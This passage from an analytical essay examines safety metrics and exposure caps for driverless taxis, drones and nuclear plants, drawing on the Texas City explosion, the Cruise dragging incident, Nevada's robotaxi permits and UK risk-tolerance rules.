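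The finding on deaths is also weaker than it sounds, because deaths are much rarer than injuries and a moderate link could easily go undetected in the records of ten companies. Hallowell and colleagues do not state how many deaths their data included or how strong a link they could have detected.

The reported size of the dataset is also wrong. The paper gives 3.26 trillion hours of work over 15 years, which would require about 109 million full-time workers, far more than ten construction companies could have employed. The figure may be a slip for 3.26 billion, which would mean about 11,000 workers per company. The error would not affect the arithmetic of rare events, but the reported scale of the dataset is not a reason to trust the result.

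### The case for injury rates

The best evidence in defense of injury rates comes from mining. In the 1930s Herbert Heinrich, a pioneer of occupational safety, proposed that severe injuries follow from a larger number of minor ones, an idea usually drawn as a triangle. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health tested this idea on federal mining records. ISHN's *The safety triangle*, an interview with the study's lead author, reports that less severe events at a mine help predict a later fatal event at the same mine. *Heinrich Revisited* (2020) also finds that minor incidents can predict deaths in a later year, though with significant caveats.

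Cooper, in *Safety Metrics*, regards the mining research as strong evidence because of its very large dataset, which in one study covered more than 25,000 establishments. He also cites contrary evidence, including an Australian study in which mining deaths persisted while lost-time injuries declined. He concludes that nobody has settled whether injury rates predict deaths.

The findings may conflict less than they seem to. Minor injuries probably predict deaths only when the two have common causes. If a mine's vehicles often bruise people, one of them may eventually kill someone, so a count of bruises is a useful warning. The immediate causes of the Texas City explosion included an overfilled tower and a broken gauge, which have little to do with how often people trip or cut themselves. The Board accepts that injury rates are important for tracking frequent, minor accidents.

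Cooper worries instead that many injuries are never recorded. Estimates for Britain suggest that workers fail to report 57 to 80 per cent of incidents, and that employers leave out about half of those they should report to the regulator. First aid and medical treatment can also be hard to tell apart, so a manager can sometimes lower the injury rate by reclassifying an injury as first aid. Bonuses for a low rate give people a reason to do this. Texas City's 2005 business plan listed as a key risk that the site was not reporting every incident "in fear of consequences".

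A strict quota can make this worse, because it limits the number of reported events, and the people who report them may be the ones penalized for exceeding it. Cooper suggests that companies also monitor incidents that killed or seriously injured someone, or could have. This would include near misses, but someone would have to judge what could have happened.

### Crash rates for driverless cars

Companies that run driverless taxis face the same statistical problems with crashes. Koopman and Widen report that Waymo and Cruise both made positive risk balance the main criterion in their public case for safety. The usual test is to compare the number of crashes per mile with a rate for human drivers. Using separate rates for different severities avoids one fault of BP's injury rate, which counted a death the same as a cut finger.

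An invented example shows what conclusions such figures can support. A fleet has driven 50 million miles. Rates are per million miles, and the intervals use the method that Hallowell and colleagues used for injuries.

| Outcome | Crashes | Fleet rate | 95% interval | Human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 40 | 0.80 | 0.59–1.09 | 2 |
| Serious injury | 2 | 0.04 | 0.01–0.15 | 0.2 |
| Death | 0 | 0 | 0–0.08 | 0.01 |

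If the human rates are a fair comparison, these figures are good evidence that the fleet has lower rates of injury and serious injury per mile than human drivers. They provide very little evidence about deaths. At the human rate, 50 million miles of driving would produce only half a death on average, so a record of none is unremarkable. The interval includes a death rate more than seven times the human one. Verifying a limit on such rare events by driving can require hundreds of millions of miles.

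Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, accepts that a lower rate of severe harm is a necessary starting point, but accuses the industry of claiming success before it has enough data on deaths. He also explains why it is hard to choose a human rate for comparison. The human average includes drunk drivers, beginners and people in 20-year-old cars without modern safety features, so a new robotaxi that drives slowly on good roads in good weather ought to beat it. He acknowledges that companies have made some progress towards fairer comparisons.

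The choice of comparison drivers can change the conclusion. Suppose sober, experienced drivers in new cars, on the same roads and in the same weather, had one injury crash per million miles instead of two. The fleet's interval of 0.59 to 1.09 would include that rate, so its advantage over those drivers might be due to chance. A city that wants to know whether robotaxis will reduce injuries should compare them with the drivers they would replace. An engineer might instead want to know whether the software drives better than a competent person with the same equipment.

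Reporting rules can distort the comparison between robotaxis and human drivers in either direction. If a company must report every scrape while human drivers often settle theirs privately, its robotaxis will look worse than they are. If the company may leave out crashes that were not its fault while the human rate includes all crashes, its robotaxis will look better than they are.

Koopman objects to the emphasis on fault for another reason. If a driver runs a red light and hits a robotaxi that had time to see the danger and stop, the robotaxi is not at fault, but a better driver would have avoided the crash. Koopman would ask whether the robotaxi did everything reasonable to avoid it, and answering that takes more judgement than counting crashes.

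A company's software also changes while the miles accumulate. If the latest version in the invented fleet has driven only 5 million of the 50 million miles and had 4 injury crashes, its rate is still 0.8, but the interval widens to between 0.31 and 2.06, which now includes the human rate of 2. Pooling all the miles gives a narrower interval but assumes that the new software is about as safe as the old, which a company would most want to check after a large update.

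Even a perfectly measured crash rate per mile can fall while total harm rises. Koopman expects cheaper rides to increase the distance people travel. If crashes per mile fell by 20 per cent and total miles rose by 50 per cent, total crashes would rise by 20 per cent. Koopman and Widen add that human-driven cars are far more dangerous than public transport, so a robotaxi that is only as safe as a human-driven car adds risk whenever it takes a passenger from a train. Koopman therefore prefers deaths per head of population as a long-term measure.

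### Harm without a crash

San Francisco's fire department reported 74 cases of robotaxi interference, almost none of which are included in a crash rate. Koopman and Widen also describe robotaxis that entered closed roads and emergency scenes. One dragged downed power lines and barrier tape along the street, and another got stuck in wet concrete.

Eleven of the 74 cases, including a collision with a fire engine, happened in or near the Tenderloin, a small, poor district of San Francisco. A citywide crash rate would hide this concentration. The Tenderloin is also one of the busiest areas for emergency calls in the United States, so robotaxis have more chances to meet a fire engine there, and the count alone doesn't show that they perform worse in the district. Finding out whether they do would require knowing how many miles they drove there and how many emergency vehicles they met.

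The total of 74 has similar limits. Koopman and Widen acknowledge that human drivers make all of these mistakes too, and without a comparable count, nobody can say whether robotaxis interfere more often per mile than human drivers. The increase from the earlier total of 55 may also partly reflect greater attention to the problem. Even without a human baseline, a fire chief can see that a stationary car is blocking the station and ask the company to move it.

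Groups of robotaxis have also stopped at the same time. In one case, a concert apparently overloaded the mobile phone network, and the cars lost their connection and were stranded on a street that was not part of the event. Koopman and Widen ask what would happen if an earthquake cut communications across the city. Many cars might then block the roads when fire engines and ambulances most needed to get through. A crash rate from years without an earthquake does not measure this tail risk.

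Robotaxis have also driven past stopped school buses, and Waymo recalled its software as a result. Passing a stopped school bus without hitting anyone does not change the crash rate, but Koopman counts it as a real safety incident. He and Widen describe another case in which a vehicle with its driving automation switched on struck and injured a child who was getting off a school bus.

### What the regulator acts on

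According to Koopman and Widen, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, acts on two grounds. A vehicle may fail a federal safety standard, which sets tests for specific features, or it may have a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety. Such a defect is usually a particular behaviour or design fault that the agency can link to a pattern of harm. The agency does not wait for a fleet's overall crash rate to become worse than that of human drivers, and it has not historically considered whether the vehicle reduces harm on balance.

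Tesla's recall of the software that rolled through stop signs followed this approach. The agency could treat the behaviour as a safety defect without first working out whether the cars crashed more often than others.

A recall can also happen when nobody has found a single reproducible fault. The agency investigated a series of collisions between emergency vehicles and cars using driving automation, which grew to at least 14 crashes, 15 injuries and one death. According to Koopman and Widen, the recall addressed a common theme in these crashes, that the software did too little to make drivers watch the road and did not restrict its use to the conditions it was designed for.

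The defect approach can address a harmful behaviour in a fleet with an excellent average crash rate, but it can miss a fleet whose average is poor for no obvious reason. Koopman points out that regulators don't recall a car merely because it crashes more often than other models. He imagines a city in which every car drives as well as an average 18-year-old, with quick reactions but a tendency to miss subtle signs of danger, and engineers can find no specific fault to repair. The roads might become more dangerous than they are now, and the defect approach would offer no remedy. A limit on the overall crash rate would provide one if the fleet had driven enough miles to show the problem.

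Koopman uses another imagined case to show why a limit on the overall rate is not enough either. Every car in the United States is autonomous, and annual road deaths fall from about 40,000 to 10,000, but all 10,000 victims are children whom speeding robotaxis hit on marked crossings after running red lights. Koopman doubts that the public would accept this despite the drop in deaths, and a regulator could easily identify the defect.

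### Counting a harm once someone has noticed it

A defender of quotas can reply, as in the case of the blocked resuscitation teams, that a regulator could count these harms and set a limit of zero for each. On this view, the crash rate was the wrong measure, as the injury rate was at Texas City.

But somebody has to know which events to count. Fire crews found robotaxis in their way before anyone had counted such incidents, so a company that tracked only crashes would have learned about the problem from the crews. Counting the incidents later made the problem easier to demonstrate.

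Some rules predated any count of robotaxi incidents. Traffic law already required drivers to give way to fire engines and stop for school buses, and it applied to the first robotaxi that failed to do so. These rules were in place early because lawmakers had learned about the dangers from human drivers, not because of the form the rules took. The stranding after the concert is a harder case for both sides, because a fleet that stops when the phone network fails is a new kind of problem. A general duty not to obstruct the road might have covered it, but somebody would still have had to foresee how the cars would fail.

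Texas City complicates the argument because the useful count already existed there. BP knew that losses of containment had risen by half in two years, but its managers' bonuses and targets depended on other numbers. Adding the right count to a list of measures would not have helped unless someone had to act on it.

Counting a known harm can help show whether a repair has worked, but this is slow when the harm is rare. Suppose a fleet illegally passes an average of three school buses a month before the company changes the software. If the change did nothing, the chance of a month without a violation would be about 5 per cent, so one clean month is fairly good evidence of improvement. If the fleet passed only one bus a year, the company would need three clean years for equally strong evidence. It would do better to run a car with the new software past a parked school bus on a test track a few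 hundred times, with the bus's lights flashing and a dummy at its door.

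## Regulatory records: caps on fleet size

A regulator can limit how many vehicles a company operates before the vehicles have driven enough miles to judge their crash rate, or before anyone has found a defect to test for. The regulator doesn't need a theory of what might go wrong to set such an exposure cap. Officials in California and Nevada have capped driverless taxi fleets, and politicians in London want the power to do the same, but their reasons differ considerably.

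### Half a fleet in San Francisco

In August 2023 Cruise, a driverless taxi company controlled by General Motors, ran about 100 cars in San Francisco by day and 300 at night. On 10 August the California Public Utilities Commission allowed it to charge for rides throughout the city at any hour. A week later, one of its cars collided with a fire engine on an emergency call. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues the permits for the cars themselves, then asked Cruise to halve its fleet, to 50 cars by day and 150 at night, while it investigated recent incidents, and Cruise agreed.

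On the evening of 2 October, 45 days after that request, a human-driven car hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to about 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

In January 2024, Cruise released a report it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, together with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Exponent found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. The car was programmed to move out of traffic after a side impact, so it started moving again.

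The Department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, judging the cars unsafe for the public. It also accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information, because officials had at first seen only the part of the video up to the initial stop. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise staff had tried to play the full video but had failed to point out the dragging, which it attributed more to poor leadership and hostility towards regulators than to a plan to deceive. Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars to change how the cars respond after a collision. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

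A cap like this one can reduce the expected number of collisions roughly in proportion to the reduction in driving. If the full fleet would have averaged 0.2 collisions of this kind in those 45 days, halving the driving would lower the average to 0.1 and the chance of at least one such collision from 18 per cent to just under 10. The reduction would be smaller if the remaining cars drove more, which was possible because the Department limited the number of cars on the road at once, not their mileage.

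The cap could not change what a car did after hitting someone, because the software would have made the same mistake in a fleet of three hundred or a fleet of one. A qualitative rule such as "after hitting a person, stay still until someone has looked under the car" addresses the dragging directly, but the car must recognise that it has hit a person, and this car had misidentified the collision. A broader rule, to stay still after any impact, would depend less on recognition but would leave more cars stopped in traffic, and blocked streets were among the city's main complaints about robotaxis.

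The suspension, in effect a cap of zero, prevented another dragging by a driverless Cruise car in California. The Department could impose it without first working out how to fix the software.

### Ten cars in Las Vegas, then five thousand

Tesla's robotaxi subsidiary applied in June 2026 to run up to 5,000 driverless cars in Clark County, which includes Las Vegas. The Nevada Transportation Authority's *Notice of Application* (2026) lists 5,000 as the maximum for the first twelve months. The application also covers both of the area's airports.

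On 27 July the regulator issued an interim order allowing Tesla ten cars. *Tesla asked Nevada for 5,000 Vegas robotaxis and got 10* (Popa, 2026) describes the order's other conditions. Tesla had to keep to an approved area along the Las Vegas Strip and could not carry passengers on roads with speed limits above 45 mph. It needed further permission to pick anyone up within a quarter of a mile of the main airport. The order also required "appropriate human supervision" and gave Tesla five working days to report any crash, system failure or car that broke down on the road.

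Less than four weeks later, on 20 August, the commissioners unanimously approved the full 5,000. According to the Nevada Transportation Authority (2026), they also approved 1,000 cars each for Waymo and Aviari, an Uber subsidiary. EVWire reports that the new approval replaced Tesla's interim order.

Good results from the first ten cars can hardly explain the increase. The day before the vote, Gioino (2026) reported in *Tesla asked Las Vegas for 5,000 robotaxi permits* that there was still no word on when Tesla's rides would start. A spokesperson for the regulator told her that ten was an interim figure and that a hearing would decide on the rest. In announcing the August approvals, the regulator listed many conditions but gave no reason for any of the three fleet sizes.

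The state's regulations suggest where those sizes came from. Under the Nevada Administrative Code's *Issuance of permit* (2018), the limit written on a permit, if there is one, depends on the application fee that the company has paid. The fee schedule, in the September 2024 text on the legal website Justia, has these bands:

| Cars in the first 12 months | Fee |
|---|---|
| Up to 100 | $6,000 |
| Up to 500 | $30,000 |
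| Up to 1,000 | $60,000 |
| Up to 2,500 | $150,000 |
| Up to 5,000 | $300,000 |
| Up to 7,000 | $420,000 |
| More than 7,000 | $500,000 |

In every band with an upper limit, the fee for the maximum number of cars works out to $60 per car. Tesla, Waymo and Aviari each requested exactly the maximum of a band and got it. The fee schedule does not explain the interim cap of ten cars, but it suggests that the 5,000 cap was the fleet size Tesla chose to request, not an estimate of how many cars could operate safely in Las Vegas.

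Tesla may not reach its limit, so the cap may not keep any of its cars off the road. Dnistran's *Nevada Opens The Door To Thousands Of Paid Robotaxis* quotes one of the company's chief engineers, who told the commissioners that 5,000 "has always been a ceiling for us". Tesla's representatives said they would be very happy with 2,500 in the next year.

### Who may consider the total

Together, the three approvals allow 7,000 cars, about twice the number of taxis licensed in Clark County (roughly 3,530). A group of taxi companies protested against Aviari's application partly on this ground. The Nevada Transportation Authority's *Meeting Notice and Agenda* (2026) includes their filing and the regulator's reply. The companies argued that the state had limited taxis for decades because too many of them increase congestion, damage the industry and create economic pressure to cut corners on safety.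 They also listed recent problems with Waymo's and Tesla's cars, including interference with emergency crews.

Commissioner Vaughn Hartung rejected the protest on 14 August, six days before the vote. State law forbids the regulator from applying taxi law to driverless fleets, and he held that the combined size of the fleets in separate applications was no basis for judging this one. He also held that the safety record of another company's cars is not a criterion for issuing a first permit. He noted that the Department of Motor Vehicles is responsible for requirements on the driving technology.

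On his reading, the law leaves little room for a cap based on safety. Nevada Revised Statutes' *Autonomous Vehicle Network Companies* (2026) obliges the regulator to issue a permit within 30 days of finding that a company meets the requirements. If each application is judged separately, nobody at this stage limits the total number of driverless cars on the Strip. Similarly, the simulated purchasing agents each stayed within their own limit, but nobody limited their combined total.

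A Clark County spokesperson told Gioino that robotaxis affect the county's fire department and main airport, although the county does not authorise them. However, the August conditions require each company to give first responders an emergency contact who is available at all hours, and to obtain the county's permission before serving the airport.

### Zoox and the timetable for learning

Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, went through the same process more slowly. It asked for no more than 100 vehicles in its first year, according to the Nevada Transportation Authority's *Notice of Application* (2025). In June 2025, the authority's *Order and Permit* (2025) allowed 65 vehicles, for free rides only, while the application was pending. In July 2026, the authority raised the limit to 100 and allowed paid rides. Zoox began charging on 10 August, after a federal exemption for its vehicles,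 which have no steering wheel or pedals.

Gioino suggests that the regulator used this gradual expansion as a template when it initially capped Tesla at ten vehicles. This is plausible, but Tesla's jump to 5,000 soon afterwards does not fit it well. Zoox's own increase also depended at least partly on paperwork. A spokeswoman for the regulator told the Las Vegas Review-Journal that Zoox would get its full permit once it submitted several compliance items. Zoox was running only about 50 vehicles in August 2026, so neither the old limit nor the new one was restricting it then.

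A temporary cap can give a regulator time to study how the vehicles behave, if the results arrive before the cap rises or expires. Nevada's statute requires two crash reports from each company. The first covers the company's first six months of operation and is due seven months after it gets its permit. The second covers the first twelve months and is due after thirteen. The fleet limits apply to the first twelve months, so the second report is due a month after they expire.

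These reports also cover little of what a regulator would need to know about safety. They give the number of crashes and the highest, lowest and average amounts paid for injuries and property damage, which the regulator uses to check whether the required insurance is sufficient. They include only crashes that occur after a company accepts a ride request and before the passengers get out. This excludes crashes involving empty cars awaiting a request, as well as incidents without a collision, such as a car blocking a fire engine. The five-day reports under Tesla's interim order covered more kinds of problems and would have arrived much sooner.

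### London: congestion and jobs

The London Assembly's transport committee recommended in October 2026 that Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, be able to limit the size of robotaxi fleets. EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026) reports that the committee also wants TfL to issue and withdraw permits when full national rules take effect, which the government plans for 2027. The committee considers the present system an interim arrangement for small trials, and its review did not establish a case for introducing driverless passenger services in London.

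Transport for London can currently consent to a service or refuse it, but cannot manage it afterwards. The mayor, Sadiq Khan, wants more control and has suggested a possible cap, but no number. He cites congestion, air quality and the livelihoods of taxi and private-hire drivers. Eastern Eye also quotes him as warning against "a big bang without proper regulation in place", which is closer to a safety argument, or at least an argument for going slowly.

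Congestion is a better reason for a fleet cap than most safety problems are. A car takes up road space however well it drives, so limiting the number of cars limits the harm directly. A cap is still imprecise, because a car in the centre at five in the afternoon slows traffic much more than one in an outer suburb at three in the morning. A charge or limit for particular streets and hours would be more precise, as would a limit on driving without passengers.

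Fleet size also affects jobs. Ten thousand perfectly safe robotaxis could take more work from drivers than a hundred dangerous ones. Whether a city should protect those jobs is a political question that can't be settled with crash records. The committee also recommends planning for retraining and redeployment.

When a cap should end depends on which of these grounds it rests on. Officials who limit a fleet because they don't yet know how safe it is should relax the limit as evidence of safety comes in, but even a perfect safety record is no reason to raise a limit meant to keep traffic moving. A city that announces a single number for all these purposes will have trouble saying later what would justify changing it. The Las Vegas taxi companies combined market share, congestion and safety in one protest, and an official who granted it on all three grounds would have had the same trouble.

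London's fleets are still small. Transport for London has cleared modified cars for trials of up to 15 vehicles, each with a licensed driver on board, and another operator is testing about 24 in the borough of Brent. The proposed cap therefore concerns future fleets and has no results to assess.

### Drones: counting the fleet or grading the flight

The US Federal Aviation Administration proposed fleet limits for drones in August 2025, as part of rules for flights beyond the operator's sight. A company with a permit, the simpler of two kinds of approval, could have up to 100 active drones for delivering packages, or up to 25 for surveying or farm work. The proposal would also sort land into five categories by population density and keep permit holders away from the densest areas.

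A company that wanted to operate more drones, or to fly over more densely populated areas, could apply for an operating certificate instead. It would then need a safety management system, a formal process for finding and addressing hazards. The limit of 100 thus works partly like the edge of a risk band, because a company can exceed it by meeting stricter requirements.

European authorities approve many of the riskier drone flights with a method called the Specific Operations Risk Assessment. The operator grades the risk to people on the ground, based on the drone's size and speed and the number of people below, and separately grades the risk of meeting a crewed aircraft. Precautions can lower the grades. Together, the grades place the flight at one of six levels, each with its own requirements for equipment, training and evidence. Neither grade depends on the size of the operator's fleet.

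The number of deaths depends on both the risk per flight hour, which the European method limits, and the number of drones, which the American proposal limits. The current version of the European method has a target of no more than one death on the ground per million flight hours. At that rate, if each drone flew 1,000 hours a year, a fleet of 100 would cause an average of 0.1 deaths a year and a fleet of 10,000 would cause ten, even though every flight met the same standard. A fleet cap prevents that growth, but 100 badly built drones over a crowded market could do more harm than 10,000 well-built ones over farmland. The American proposal therefore needs its density categories as well as its fleet limits.

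### Limiting harm that nobody has identified

The best argument for caps applies when officials don't know what kind of harm to expect. Suppose a fleet drives H hours, and that each kind of harmful event i happens at a rate rᵢ per hour and does damage dᵢ. The expected damage is

H × (r₁d₁ + r₂d₂ + … + rₙdₙ)

A risk budget requires estimates of the damage, a list of incident types must be complete, and a rule must describe the situation it applies to. A cap needs none of this because it reduces the number of hours, H. Halving the hours halves the expected damage, including damage from events nobody has thought of. California's officials set their limit in response to one set of incidents, but it presumably also reduced the chance of a vehicle dragging someone, which nobody had in mind.

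When a failure affects a whole fleet at once, a cap can reduce the damage by more than the simple formula suggests, because the damage grows faster than the number of cars. If ten cars lose their phone connection, they can block ten places at most, and a city can tow them. Five thousand could stop traffic across Las Vegas, including the tow trucks needed to clear them.

A cap on fleet size reliably limits total damage only if each unit can do limited damage. That is a fair assumption for most cars, though a single car could hit a fuel tanker. It is a poor assumption for software agents, because one with the wrong permissions can delete an entire database.

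The other half of the argument is that caps give people time to learn, and its strength depends on how they discover a fault. Suppose each car drives 50,000 miles a year and a software fault blocks a fire engine once every 100,000 miles. Ten cars would cause five blockages a year, and 5,000 cars would cause 2,500. If engineers notice the pattern after the third blockage, each fleet will have caused three by then, the small one in about seven months and the large one in less than half a day. Up to that point, the cap has delayed the harm without reducing it.

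A cap reduces the number of blockages that occur while engineers repair a fault. If the repair takes two months, the small fleet causes about one more blockage in that time and the large fleet causes more than 400, unless someone stops the cars. A cap is therefore most useful when investigation and repair take a long time and officials can't or won't suspend the whole fleet. It is much less useful against a fault that engineers can fix overnight.

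### What caps cost

Small fleets also produce evidence slowly. If each car drives 50,000 miles a year, a fleet of ten would need 600 years to complete the 300-million-mile test for a limit of one death per 100 million miles, while a fleet of 5,000 would need a little over a year. If a regulator refuses to raise a cap until the company has proved that its death rate is within the limit, the cap itself may make that proof impossible.

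This objection is weaker for common problems, which a small fleet can reveal. In the example above, ten cars would produce five blocked fire engines in the first year, enough for an investigation. Simulation or staged tests can cover some of the rare failures. Regulators could therefore sensibly raise the cap in steps, as the remaining questions become harder to answer with few cars. If driverless cars turn out to be safer than human drivers, each step that comes too late also leads to some injuries that the cars would have prevented.

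Caps are also blunt, because a car that has learned to handle fire engines counts the same as one that hasn't. They give a company no reward for improving a car unless someone has promised to raise the limit in return. The other conditions in Tesla's interim order targeted risk more directly. The ban on faster roads reduced the energy of any collision, and the supervision requirement gave a person a chance to correct the car's mistakes.

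Critics also say that officials set caps by bargaining. The records support a slightly different complaint, that the published reasons for the caps in California and Nevada did not include a calculation of how much harm the permitted fleet might cause. California's officials asked Cruise to halve its existing fleet, and Nevada's approved what the companies had requested and paid for. A calculation would have been rough, but later officials could have corrected it.

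None of these cases can show how much harm a cap prevents. Cruise had one dragging incident in 45 days under its limit, but there was no similar city where it kept its full fleet for comparison. Even a fall in incidents would have been hard to interpret, because officials acted just after an unusually bad period, and such periods tend to be followed by more ordinary ones anyway.

A few cases can still disprove a general claim. In San Francisco, a car from a halved fleet severely injured someone, and the cap did nothing to make that kind of injury less severe. In Las Vegas, a regulator multiplied a limit by 500 without publishing any results from the smaller fleet, so a low starting number does not guarantee a period of learning. To measure the effect of a cap, officials could raise it in comparable districts at different times, in an order drawn by lot, and count blocked emergency vehicles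 per mile and per week in each. They would have to choose those measures before the companies and the taxi drivers know which districts will go first.

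## Mixed designs: how they are built and justified

Regulators tend to combine several forms of limit, such as a cap on fleet size and a rule about how cars behave around fire engines, because neither covers both how many cars a city can absorb and what each car may do. They then have to decide whether a numerical limit replaces a qualitative one or only helps people apply it, and which limit prevails when two conflict.

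### Numbers that serve a sentence

Nuclear regulators have argued about numerical and qualitative safety standards for longer than the car industry has. In 1954 the US Congress required "adequate protection" of the public from reactors but did not define it. For the next two decades, engineers had no accepted way to calculate how likely a serious accident was. They had one by the time of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and an advisory committee urged the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to set numerical goals. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published in 2025, describes what followed.

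In 1986 the agency adopted two safety goals, both in words:

- Nuclear plants should add no significant risk to the life and health of individual members of the public.
- The risk to society should be comparable to or lower than that of viable competing ways to generate electricity, and should not add significantly to society's other risks.

Two numerical objectives support them:

- For an average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents.
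- For people within ten miles, the risk of dying of cancer because of the plant should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk of dying of cancer from all other causes.

For example, if other accidents killed one person in 2,000 each year, a reactor could add a risk of at most one in two million.

The agency uses the objectives to gauge whether plants meet the goals, but a risk above 0.1 per cent does not automatically count as "significant". A plant below that figure must still comply with every regulation. In 1990 the agency added that risk estimates were too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. It told its staff to use the goals to judge the regulations and to decide case by case whether a plant protected the public adequately.

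The cancer objective also does not measure whether the societal goal is met. The advisory committee agreed in 1985 that the objective concerns individual risk, because it does not depend on how many people are affected. A plant near a city and an identical plant near a village could have the same ratio, although an accident near the city could kill far more people. The 1986 policy partly compensated for this with wording that emphasised sites in less populated areas.

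For everyday decisions, the staff needed figures tied more directly to the plant's equipment. They chose a limit of one severely damaged core per 10,000 years of reactor operation, and at most a one in ten chance that the containment building would then fail. Together these allow about one release per 100,000 years of operation. A single limit on releases at that level would also allow a plant whose core was very rarely damaged but whose containment always failed, which the two limits together rule out.

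The policy also proposed that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of operation, but it didn't define "large". In 1993 the staff concluded that any definition would make this figure several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives it was supposed to serve, and the agency stopped trying to define it. By then the advisory committee had written tests for such lower-level figures, which should each be consistent with the level above, simplify it, and not be so strict as to amount to a new policy.

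The goals left out some harms because nobody could put a number on them. A staff group recommended excluding the loss of farmland, water and monuments, except for their economic value, and the final goals cover only health. The agency could have covered these harms with a sentence such as "an accident should not make a town uninhabitable". Even a policy that gives priority to qualitative goals can therefore neglect concerns that are not quantified.

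The agency tried an earlier version of the goals for two years and compared a few of its past decisions with what the goals would have implied. The decisions generally agreed with the goals, although the result depended on how staff applied the goals and handled uncertainty. This is about as close as anyone has come to testing a mixed design, but it did not compare accidents under mixed limits with accidents under a single form of limit. No such comparison seems to exist for driverless cars or software agents either. Support for mixed designs comes mostly from argument and regulators' practice.

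Reactor developers who choose a newer licensing route, in force since 29 April 2026, must meet both numerical and qualitative limits. According to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), the rule sets a radiation limit of 25 rem at specified boundaries for a standard set of accidents. For other events, developers must use risk measures that the NRC accepts, and they may not rely exclusively on one engineered feature, one human action or one programme of controls. This last, qualitative limit protects the public if the risk calculation is wrong, because a developer cannot rely on a single valve just because its calculations show that the valve almost never fails.

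### Three zones of risk

Britain's Health and Safety Executive divides risk into three zones in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). Risks in the top zone are unacceptable whatever their benefits, except in extraordinary circumstances, while those in the bottom zone are broadly acceptable. In the middle zone, people tolerate a risk for its benefits, provided that whoever creates it has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable.

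The boundaries are guidelines. The top zone starts at about a one in 10,000 chance of death per year for a member of the public and about one in 1,000 for a worker. The bottom zone starts at about one in a million for both. The meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes from a 1949 court case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. An employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

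Suppose hospital robots expose each patient to a one in 20,000 chance of death per year, which puts the risk in the middle zone. A better sensor would halve this risk. With 200 patients in the building, it would prevent an average of 0.05 deaths over ten years. If the hospital values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is worth £100,000. A sensor that costs £150,000 fails an ordinary cost-benefit test, but its cost is not grossly disproportionate to the benefit, so the hospital should install it. The hospital could refuse one that costs £5 million. The law sets no fixed ratio at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate.

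The American advisory committee proposed something very similar in 1980. Each of its risk limits was a pair of numbers, an upper limit that no plant could exceed and a lower goal. It suggested that further improvements were worthwhile if they cost no more than $1 million for each delayed cancer death prevented or $5 million for each early death prevented.

Critics of such duties worry that discretion leads to leniency. The operator usually estimates both the cost and the benefit of a precaution, and has a reason to overstate the cost. The zones limit this problem, since no estimate can justify a risk in the top zone. In the middle zone, the words "grossly disproportionate" put the burden of proof on the operator, but someone still has to check the estimates.

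American regulators now propose to drop part of this duty for radiation. Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026) reports that a proposed rule from July 2026 would remove the requirement to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" and leave the numerical limits unchanged. The law firm Pillsbury explains that inspectors would check compliance with the limits but no longer ask whether an operator's own goals were strict enough. According to Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, the agency considered and rejected a "go/no-go" system based entirely on fixed dose limits. The agency also kept its linear model of radiation harm, in which every additional dose adds some risk. However, for a worker whose dose is just under the limit, the proposal might differ little from a go/no-go system, because inspectors would not ask under either one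 whether a cheap shield could halve that dose.

### Safety as a set of constraints

Koopman and Widen would redefine safety so that a system is acceptable if a safety case shows that it meets all its safety constraints. A safety constraint is any limit that stakeholders' requirements place on risk or on other aspects of the system. Examples include a ceiling on net risk, limits on individual risks, limits on exposure to particular patterns of risk, and requirements that are hard to trace to risk.

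They also redefine risk to include patterns of losses and how much those losses matter to the people affected. Several small incidents can therefore matter more than the sum of their individual losses, for example if they all happen in one poor district. Some constraints are meant to prevent such patterns from forming. For instance, they suggest that a robotaxi should avoid a road where another has just got stuck.

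The main difference from a risk budget is that a good result on one constraint cannot make up for a bad result on another. Koopman and Widen illustrate this with a hypothetical in which driverless cars halve total road deaths but double pedestrian deaths. The following figures are invented:

| Deaths per year | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 7,000 | 14,000 |
| Everyone else | 33,000 | 6,000 |
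| Total | 40,000 | 20,000 |

The new cars would easily meet a ceiling on net risk. Koopman and Widen argue that some stakeholders would still find the outcome a problem. Pedestrians would face twice the danger so that others could travel more safely, and many pedestrians would get nothing in return. The cars would violate a constraint that pedestrian deaths must not rise.

Rejecting them also leads to deaths. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Kalra and Groves of the RAND Corporation, makes the best-known case for early deployment. It compares allowing driverless cars once they are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 per cent safer. Allowing them early saved more lives in nearly all the scenarios, and in some it saved hundreds of thousands over several decades. In the invented example, each year of delay results in 20,000 more deaths.

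Koopman and Widen could answer that a city doesn't have to choose between these cars and none. Suppose the cars slow down wherever people walk, which brings pedestrian deaths back to 7,000. Some passengers find the slower cars annoying and drive themselves, so other deaths rise from 6,000 to 8,000. The total is 15,000, and the constraint has led to a design that saves more lives than the original. If the slower cars put off so many passengers that other deaths rose to 15,000, the total would be 22,000, and protecting pedestrians would add 2,000 deaths a year overall.

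Defenders of a pedestrian constraint could also point out that nobody would know the death totals in advance. A company needs hundreds of millions of miles of driving to show that its cars have a low death rate, but it can test within weeks whether they brake for pedestrians at night. RAND's argument depends on a known improvement in safety, while a pedestrian constraint protects people when the improvement is still in doubt.

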